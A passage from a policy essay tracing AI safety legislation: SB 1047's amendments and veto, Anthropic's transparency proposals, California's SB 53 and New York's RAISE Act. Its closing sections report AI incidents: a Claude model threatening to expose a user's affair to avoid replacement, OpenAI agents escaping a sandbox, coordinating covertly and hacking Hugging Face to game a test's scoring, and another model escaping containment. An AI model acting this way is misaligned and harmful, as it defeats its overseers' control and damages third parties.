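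The final text, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), limited the large fines to violations that caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction over any violation, and releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was still a violation. California would thus have had some power to block a release through the courts, where the state would have had the burden of proof.

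In one respect, the legislature limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic was willing to let the state punish a developer that published no plan. Under the final text, the large fines did not apply to that failure unless it led to harm or an imminent threat. Otherwise, the attorney general could do little more than seek a court order requiring publication. The fines were also small compared with the harms in question. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, although the attorney general could also seek damages.

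Anthropic got almost the liability clause it had asked for. Courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would be conclusive. The legislature also replaced the June bill's requirement that a protocol give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the August version, the protocol had to meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care. Californians already owed each other ordinary care under the state's civil code, so the new wording mainly made clear that a developer's duty extended to what other people did with its model.

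The amended bill eliminated the Frontier Model Division but kept much of its work. The state's Government Operations Agency would issue binding rules for auditors, as well as safety guidance that developers had to consider but did not have to follow. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve both. Anthropic had wanted the agency to have the power to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so that the law could cover fewer models over time. The legislature let the agency move the threshold in either direction from 2027.

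The other requests were narrower, and several of them failed.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Drop the rule on uniform prices | Yes |
| Remove criminal penalties and mentions of perjury | Yes |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | In substance: the duties before release exempt reasonable evaluation |
| Publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing papers with a state office | Mostly: the attorney general also gets a copy and may see the full version |
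| Count a modified model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: above $10 million and 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Demand less exact and repeatable accounts of tests | Partly: developers record tests in repeatable detail when reasonably possible |
| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly: the list of remedies no longer names deletion, but courts may order any relief they think appropriate |
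| Drop the customer checks by cluster operators | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report lies about the safety plan or breaches of it | No: employees may report any model that poses an unreasonable risk, even if the employer broke no law |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No |
| Exclude military and intelligence uses and delete the catch-all category of harm | No, apart from an exemption where the bill conflicts with a federal contract |

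### The August letter and the veto

Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on August 21, a week before the Assembly's vote. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the version it had proposed and the original, and judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

Anthropic thought the bill's greatest benefit was making companies honest about their safety plans. Some companies still had no plan, and nothing stopped the rest from misleading the public about theirs. Anthropic also expected the liability clause to push companies to research how to prevent catastrophes. Its remaining concerns were mostly about overreach. The attorney general might use injunctions too freely. Auditors also had to check compliance with every part of the bill, including its vague duty of reasonable care, and this could indirectly bring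 back enforcement before any harm had occurred. But Anthropic thought a sensible administration could manage these problems, and it called the burden on companies like itself feasible.

Anthropic expected AI to make serious misuse possible in perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. It thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and it proposed compulsory outside testing slightly sooner than that, in June 2026.

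The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by about three to one, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's structure.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection was that it selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, and applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and said California did not have to wait for Congress or a catastrophe before acting.

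The point about small models has some force, since the $100 million floor excluded them however dangerous they were. But it is an odd reason to leave large models unregulated, and a bill that covered small models too would have hurt the start-ups whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The bill's duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters, and a company that can't tell in advance who will misuse a general-purpose model can hardly limit its precautions to risky customers. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument for safety advocates in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that once a developer has built a dangerous system, telling people what they may do with it achieves little, because nobody can enforce the restriction on the users, let alone on the system.

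Wiener's response, as Legal Dive reported it, was that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's part

Many people in the safety community had thought Anthropic was the company most likely to support such a bill, and its July letter shocked some of them. In one online discussion, a reader asked for proof that Anthropic had written it and singled out the passage about holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of setting precautions beforehand. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the idea to barring the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. After the amendments, Consumer Watchdog, a California campaign group, said the bill's framework was intact but Anthropic's recommendations had loosened legal liability.

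The critics had two complaints, one stronger than the other. One was that Anthropic had weakened the bill, which is plainly true of enforcement. Under the July version, a developer with a bad safety plan faced a large fine, but under the August version it faced only an injunction unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had also retreated from Amodei's Senate testimony of the year before, which favoured compulsory tests, and now did not want a state to enforce even the contents of a safety plan. Tegmark's comparison, however, overlooks how much less settled AI testing was than clinical trials.

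The other complaint was that Anthropic took the concessions and then stopped short of an endorsement. The company had some defence. It had promised support only in return for all its amendments, received about half, and still told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. OpenAI opposed the same text. Anthropic's statement that it could comply was also useful evidence for a governor weighing claims that the law would drive AI companies out of California. But "we are not certain" is a weak phrase to send to a politician looking for a reason to say no, and by then a plain endorsement would have done Anthropic little harm.

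Supporters of the bill mostly defended the amendments in public. Wiener called them "very reasonable" and said they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presented them as the result of constructive talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Both men needed legislators' votes and the governor's signature, so their praise is poor evidence that they preferred the amended bill to the original, but it does show that they thought the amended bill was still worth passing.

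It is doubtful that the concessions achieved anything. They may have helped the bill pass the Assembly, but none of the reasons in Newsom's veto message concerned pre-harm enforcement. He objected to choosing models by size, a criterion Anthropic had accepted and had wanted to make even narrower. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, and the industry's lobbying may have influenced him more than anything in the bill's text.

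Anthropic's view of the bill later became less favorable. When it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, in 2025, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the July 2024 version of SB 1047 better than the version that reached Newsom. In its August letter, Anthropic had called the required protocols flexible and said that their details were up to the companies.

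Amodei returned to SB 1047 in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he admits to "mixed feelings" about the bill. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee dangers from biological weapons and from models that act on their own, but not what form those dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have burdened companies with useless requirements and missed the real risks. Amodei says this happened repeatedly with the Responsible Scaling Policy, where a fixed list of requirements is likely to direct 95% of the effort (an illustrative figure) to things that hardly matter. A company can correct such a mistake by rewriting its own policy, whereas a legislature may take years.

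This matches what Anthropic wrote in July 2024, so the company did not invent it later as an excuse. But Amodei's essay also says the company concluded that transparency was the right approach for that period, whereas in its 2024 letters Anthropic asked for more than transparency. In August 2024 it wanted "harder incentives" alongside disclosure, and the first one it suggested was stronger liability for catastrophes.

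## Anthropic's transparency proposals of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic was still asking for incentives of this kind in October 2024, a month after Newsom's veto. By July 2025 it had published an outline for its own proposed law, which left out most of these incentives. The outline would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer would have decided what to promise in its framework.

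### The statement of October 2024

In *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months because models were improving quickly. In October 2023 its model Claude 2 could solve about 2% of the real programming problems in a standard test, and a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49%. On a test of graduate-level science, the best score rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to human experts' 81.2%. Anthropic's testers found that models could already help with many of the tasks in a cyberattack. For biological and chemical weapons, the company thought a model's advantage over existing software and internet tools was still fairly small but growing fast. It warned that if governments delayed, they might later panic and pass rules that slowed progress and prevented little harm.

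The eighteen months ran out in April 2026. By then California and New York had enacted transparency laws, but Congress had passed nothing comparable.

Anthropic wanted any law to have three elements, starting with transparency. Companies would have to adopt and publish a policy like its own RSP, describing in general terms which abilities would trigger which safeguards. They would also publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Anthropic wanted "some mechanism" to verify that what they published was accurate, but did not say who would run it.

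The second element was an incentive to adopt better policies, since Anthropic conceded that transparency alone would allow very weak ones. Anthropic suggested several methods without choosing among them. Regulators could name the dangers that every policy had to address and leave the details to companies, or they could set the standards a policy had to meet. They could also compare policies and hold a company to account if its own was obviously worse than the best practice elsewhere. So in October 2024 Anthropic was open to something close to the binding standards that advocacy groups demanded from the Senate two years later.

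The third element was simplicity, which Anthropic wanted partly for political reasons. It feared that people would associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules. SB 1047's requirement of uniform prices for computing power is a fair example of the kind of rule it wanted to avoid. The company accepted that regulation would cost something, and aimed for a large reduction in risk at a small cost. It also wanted a proposal that "a critical mass of stakeholders" could support, and said it was not attached to any particular proposal.

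### The White House submission and the moratorium

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6, putting the government's own ability to test models first and also calling for tighter export controls on chips. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models under voluntary agreements. It said officials would also need classified computing facilities and staff who understood both AI and national security.

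Anthropic said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that models posed them. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. In the same submission, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved worryingly at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also found that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to be a direct threat.

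In the submission, Anthropic also asked for new security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models, and for government contracts that would reward companies for better security. It was more cautious about disclosure, and spoke of encouraging companies towards a common standard. Later that month Anthropic made a firmer case in its response to a draft report from the expert group that Newsom had set up after his veto. It pointed out that no law required a frontier developer to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish the tests it ran. Not every company did these things, and Anthropic believed governments could change this cheaply.

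Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Their budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times in June 2025. His article opens with a test, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don’t Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, in which a Claude model learned that its user planned to replace it and threatened to reveal the user's affair. Anthropic had staged the situation to look for early signs of danger, and Amodei compared it to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel. Anthropic published such results voluntarily, and Amodei wanted the law to require every large developer to publish theirs.

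According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei understood the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws. But he argued that a ten-year ban on such laws was "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he said, the ban would leave the country with no state or federal rules. He proposed a national transparency standard instead. States could pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime, which the national standard could later supersede.

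The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025). Anthropic can't claim much of the credit, since the Teamsters, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the National Conference of State Legislatures had all objected too. In October, under pressure from critics who called the company hostile to the administration, Amodei described the moratorium as a single point of disagreement and repeated that one federal rule would be better than many state ones (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025).

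That preference worried some of the moratorium's other opponents. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argued in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a federal law requiring only basic disclosure, and barring states from demanding more, could do as much harm as having no regulation. They recalled that Microsoft had backed a facial recognition law in Washington State that provided for optional audits, when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. Their argument mainly concerned AI in schools, workplaces and hospitals, but it applies just as well to catastrophic risks. Amodei's article left room for such a federal law.

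### The July 2025 framework

On July 7, six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic released a two-page outline of a transparency law. The accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), offered it to federal, state and international lawmakers. The outline did not mention preemption.

Under Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, lawmakers would define a frontier model by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, and the developer's revenue and research spending. Small companies would be exempt. Anthropic suggested example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test matters because a revenue test alone would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing.

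The proposal's central duty is to write and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces "unreasonable" catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that do significant harm by acting against the intentions of their developers and users. It must also name the officer responsible and set out how the company can amend it and how employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Before releasing a model, the company must confirm that it has put the framework into practice. The company must also keep old versions for five years, which would let an investigator check what it had promised at the time.

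The company publishes the framework on its website, along with a statement certifying that it complies. When it releases a model, or gives an existing one a substantial new ability, it publishes a system card that summarises the tests, their results and the safeguards the framework required. A model that the company uses only internally needs no system card, so the public might learn nothing about unreleased models like those in the incidents of 2026.

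The outline would let companies redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would seriously endanger the public or the model's security, provided they note each omission and briefly justify it. The public safety exception is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help somebody make one. "Confidential business information" is a much looser category, and the outline gives no official the right to read what companies withhold, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full safety plan.

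The law would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations. The outline does not specify the size of these penalties. Companies would have 30 days to correct a violation, but it is unclear whether this grace period covers deliberate lies. A developer that skipped a promised test could therefore release the model, run the test after somebody complained, and perhaps owe no penalty.

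Anthropic also meant the ban on false statements to protect whistleblowers. Existing protections generally cover employees who report lawbreaking by their employer. A company that ignores a voluntary safety policy may have broken no law, so an employee who exposes it may have no protection. If lying about compliance were illegal, the existing protections would apply. They would still not protect an employee who thought the framework itself was reckless if the company was following it honestly. Anthropic had asked for much the same limit in its letter on SB 1047. When it restated its federal proposal in December 2025, it added an explicit ban on punishing employees who raise concerns about violations.

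### What Anthropic dropped and what it left out

The biggest loss was the second element of the October statement, which listed methods for improving weak policies. The outline kept only part of one method, by naming the dangers a framework must address. It did not let regulators set standards or act against a company whose safeguards were far below its competitors'. It also left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had favoured in 2024. It reduced the verification of companies' statements to self-certification with penalties for lying, which works only if someone detects the lie.

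The list of dangers was also shorter. Cyberattacks were the first risk Anthropic had discussed in October 2024, but the July definition covers them only when a model attacks computers against its developer's wishes, not when a person uses a model to carry them out. The post doesn't explain the omission.

Anthropic's outline does not require companies to explain in their Secure Development Frameworks how they protect model weights from theft. Anthropic had told the White House in March that frontier models were prime targets for thieves, and had praised the Californian experts for wanting companies to disclose their precautions. The outline also does not require outside evaluation, although Anthropic said it already used outside testers to supplement its own work. Companies would not have to report safety incidents to anyone, and no official could block a model's release on the grounds that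 it was dangerous.

### The case for disclosure first

Anthropic asked for so little mainly because testing methods become outdated within months. It expected that industry, government and researchers would need "months to years" to agree on safety standards, and presented disclosure as an interim measure. In a September 2025 interview for KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said precise compulsory tests would have been too rigid and soon obsolete. His later complaint about misdirected effort under the RSP supports the same conclusion.

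This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law. It doesn't explain why the outline left out independent evaluators, who can use whatever tests are current, or a general duty to take reasonable precautions, which need not mention any test. A shortage of qualified evaluators might have been a reason to wait, but the July post does not give that reason. Politics may explain more, since the proposal came only days after Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Anthropic had said all along that it wanted something many people could support. Even so, the White House did not take up the idea. When the administration published its AI plan later in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it and called transparency standards a crucial next step.

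Anthropic also argued that disclosure would produce evidence for later laws. People disagreed about whether and when models could cause catastrophes, and published tests would help answer those questions. Legislatures could then see which safeguards worked and copy them into law. Publication would also help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones, which Anthropic hoped would make companies compete on safety.

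The evidence would be uneven, however, because a company that hardly tests its models has little to report and may look safer than one that tests thoroughly and publishes alarming results. Competition on safety has limits too. Most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer, and customers have little reason to pay more for a model that is safer for everybody else, though large businesses might avoid a supplier with an embarrassing safety record.

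### Complying while unsafe

Safety advocates objected mainly to the lack of a minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued against California's new transparency law, which works much like Anthropic's outline. Under that law, a large company could in effect announce that it did "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thought them unimportant. The law also would not require the company to reduce a serious danger it later found in a model already on the market.

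Anthropic's outline would require companies to describe how they mitigate unreasonable risks, so a prosecutor might argue that a framework with no safeguards doesn't comply. But the company could reply that it considered its risks reasonable, and under the outline nobody would have the power to overrule that judgement before a court did.

Making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making them. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test to meet a launch date, while a competitor never promises to test. Only the first has broken the law, although the second is probably more dangerous. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. Companies can also withdraw promises they have already made. Anthropic said a law would ensure that companies could not stop disclosing their practices as models became more powerful.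 That is true, but a company could still weaken its safeguards if it followed its own procedure for amending its framework and published the result. Anthropic's later loosening of the RSP would have been lawful on those terms.

Anthropic never denied that companies could comply by publishing weak policies, but it argued that existing law required even less, and that publishing a bad policy would at least expose the company to criticism and give legislators a reason to act. It wanted the requirements to start light and adapt as people agreed on good practice, rather than risk fixing the wrong standard too early. In the KQED interview, Amodei said that SB 53, the California bill, could go further, so he did not regard disclosure as the final step. By June 2026, he and Anthropic had decided that transparency alone was no longer enough.

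The answer is persuasive as a defence of a first law. Some companies would write a better framework to avoid the embarrassment of publishing one with no commitments. But the Californian expert group whose draft Anthropic had welcomed also concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quote. The group cited the tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the available evidence, and called for independent verification.

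Starting with disclosure also works only if the legislature returns later to complete the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered this plausible in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, but thought Congress might take years to correct a federal law even if everyone agreed on the change. The group therefore wanted a federal agency with the power to update the rules. Anthropic's outline contains no such agency, although the company expected the requirements to change over time. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

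## The transparency laws in California and New York

In the second half of 2025, California and New York both enacted laws resembling Anthropic's outline. In California, Scott Wiener followed the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29. The Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said the law would build public trust without holding back innovation. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, so the evidence on how such laws work in practice comes from California.

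### What developers must publish under SB 53

SB 53 distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers and applies its main duties only to the latter. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. This revenue cutoff is higher than the one in Anthropic's outline, and California left out the outline's alternative test based on spending, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales is exempt from most of the law.

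A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company:

- decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, and what safeguards it then applies
- reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outsiders to assess its risks
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft
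- identifies and responds to safety incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it

The items on stolen weights and safety incidents go beyond Anthropic's outline. But as in the outline, no official assesses whether the company's approach is sound. The company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

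Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers can publish a short report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

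Developers do not have to publish reports on models they use only internally. However, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If it finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

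1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

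The first three apply only after someone has been hurt or the kind of event the law calls catastrophic has caused harm. Only the fourth works as an early warning, and it has two conditions. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised totals every year, starting on January 1, 2027.

The whistleblower rules are stronger than those Anthropic wanted in 2024. They protect an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The employee may report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done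 the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The special protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, which reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially misleading statement about its risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but SB 53 itself provides no fine for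 it. SB 1047 would have let courts order a developer to change unsafe practices, but SB 53 does not.

### The audit that California dropped

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, as the sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. CSIS found that legislators toughened the bill in July 2025 by adding a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed that duty from the final text. The law still requires a company's transparency report to cover its use of outside evaluators, but a company that used none can comply by disclosing that.

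Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, days before the legislature passed it. The bill gave companies 15 days to report incidents, the period Anthropic had unsuccessfully sought for SB 1047. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

Anthropic also suggested three improvements. It worried that a threshold based only on computing power could miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. The last matters most, because under SB 53 the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Anthropic did not ask California to restore the outside evaluator, though this was the obvious request, because without one the state depends on companies to report their own failings.

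### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 was final. Its sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan, who used to work in the technology industry, and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The June version had more in common with SB 1047 than with Anthropic's outline. It required developers to publish a safety protocol and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This prohibition set a minimum level of safety, though a vague one, that the attorney general could enforce before anybody was hurt.

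Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, criticised the bill on X that month. He said Anthropic had no formal position on it, but he thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply. He expected the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents to produce a large number of unnecessary reports. He also complained that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted, and that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations could threaten smaller companies.

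Bores replied publicly that this was misleading. The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, so it did not threaten start-ups of ordinary size. Courts rarely impose the maximum fine for a trivial breach. Financial companies in New York already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks, and the first report could be short. Bores also argued that a right to correct violations would leave the attorney general with almost no power, and remarked that Clark had not mentioned the dangers Anthropic usually stressed.

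Bores was right about small companies, and Clark should not have repeated an argument that the industry's lobbyists were already using against the bill. Clark's point about definitions was better. The June text counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Reasonable engineers could disagree about when a strange laboratory result met that test. A month later, Anthropic included a 30-day period for correcting violations in its own outline.

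Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session. The agreed text closely follows SB 53.

| | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cutoff for companies | $500 million in revenue | $100 million in training compute | $500 million in revenue |
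| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | Never in this form | January 2027 |

The most important provision lost was the ban on releasing dangerous models. CSIS found that the signed law also lacks the outside audits in the first draft, which had met fierce opposition, and has no whistleblower protections of its own. In return, New York gets an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will oversee large developers, publish annual reports and have the power to issue rules. California has no equivalent. The power to issue rules partly meets Anthropic's request that regulators be able to update them.

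Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the New York law when Hochul signed it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told the New York Times that two of the largest states had now passed transparency laws and that Congress should build on them. Anthropic had got most of what Clark wanted. The fines were a tenth of the June figures and the definitions were closer to California's, although the 72-hour deadline remained. Anthropic's support in December is therefore consistent with Clark's criticism in June, but the law was much weaker than the one Bores had defended.

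### The first year of disclosure

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and the protection of model weights. Anthropic's July 2025 outline had left out cyberattacks by people using a model, so on this point the company disclosed more than it had asked the law to require.

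The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic described it as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Keeping two documents has an advantage for the public, since a company can promise more in its voluntary policy without risking a fine every time it falls short. But California can't readily enforce those more ambitious promises. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not violate SB 53, although lying about how the company manages catastrophic risk would, whichever document the lie concerned.

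Companies can still withdraw their promises openly. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds. SB 53 allows this if a company publishes the change to its framework with a justification, but does not require the justification to be good.

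The first prominent accusation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, appeared to require extra safeguards for such a model in case it acted against its developer's wishes. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

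This dispute shows SB 53 working in one respect, because an outside group could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published promise and accuse it of breaking the law. But OpenAI wrote the promise and then offered its own interpretation of it. If a court accepted that the text was ambiguous, other developers would have a reason to write ambiguous promises too. OpenAI would owe at most $1 million for the violation if the court rejected its defence. It isn't clear whether the attorney general pursued the complaint.

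Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported, because the first totals are due in January 2027. Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. In *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to enforce the new AI laws, but his most important case against a frontier developer so far rests on older laws.

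### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's account, as KQED reported it, the models ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

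The nonprofit evaluator METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks by themselves) were supposed to be isolated from one another but had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents attacked another company to do better on a test.

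Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and stopped it. The California Attorney General's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were outside the test environment.

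SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining possible ground for a report was the provision on models that deceive their developer. That provision excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and evade controls, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion better fits an April 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which escaped from a closed environment after a researcher asked it to try.

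So the incident was arguably reportable. The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026) described the agents as having covered their tracks, which sounds like deception. But exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The June version of RAISE would have made the state's case easier because its definition of an incident covered actions no user had requested and failures of a developer's controls, both of which occurred here. The breadth of that definition was one of Clark's main complaints.

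Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, contrasted OpenAI with a Californian vegetable company that had withdrawn its lettuce while federal officials investigated an outbreak of illness. He said OpenAI was carrying on while admitting that the same thing might happen again. Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have required OpenAI to file a report but not to stop.

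### California's suit against OpenAI

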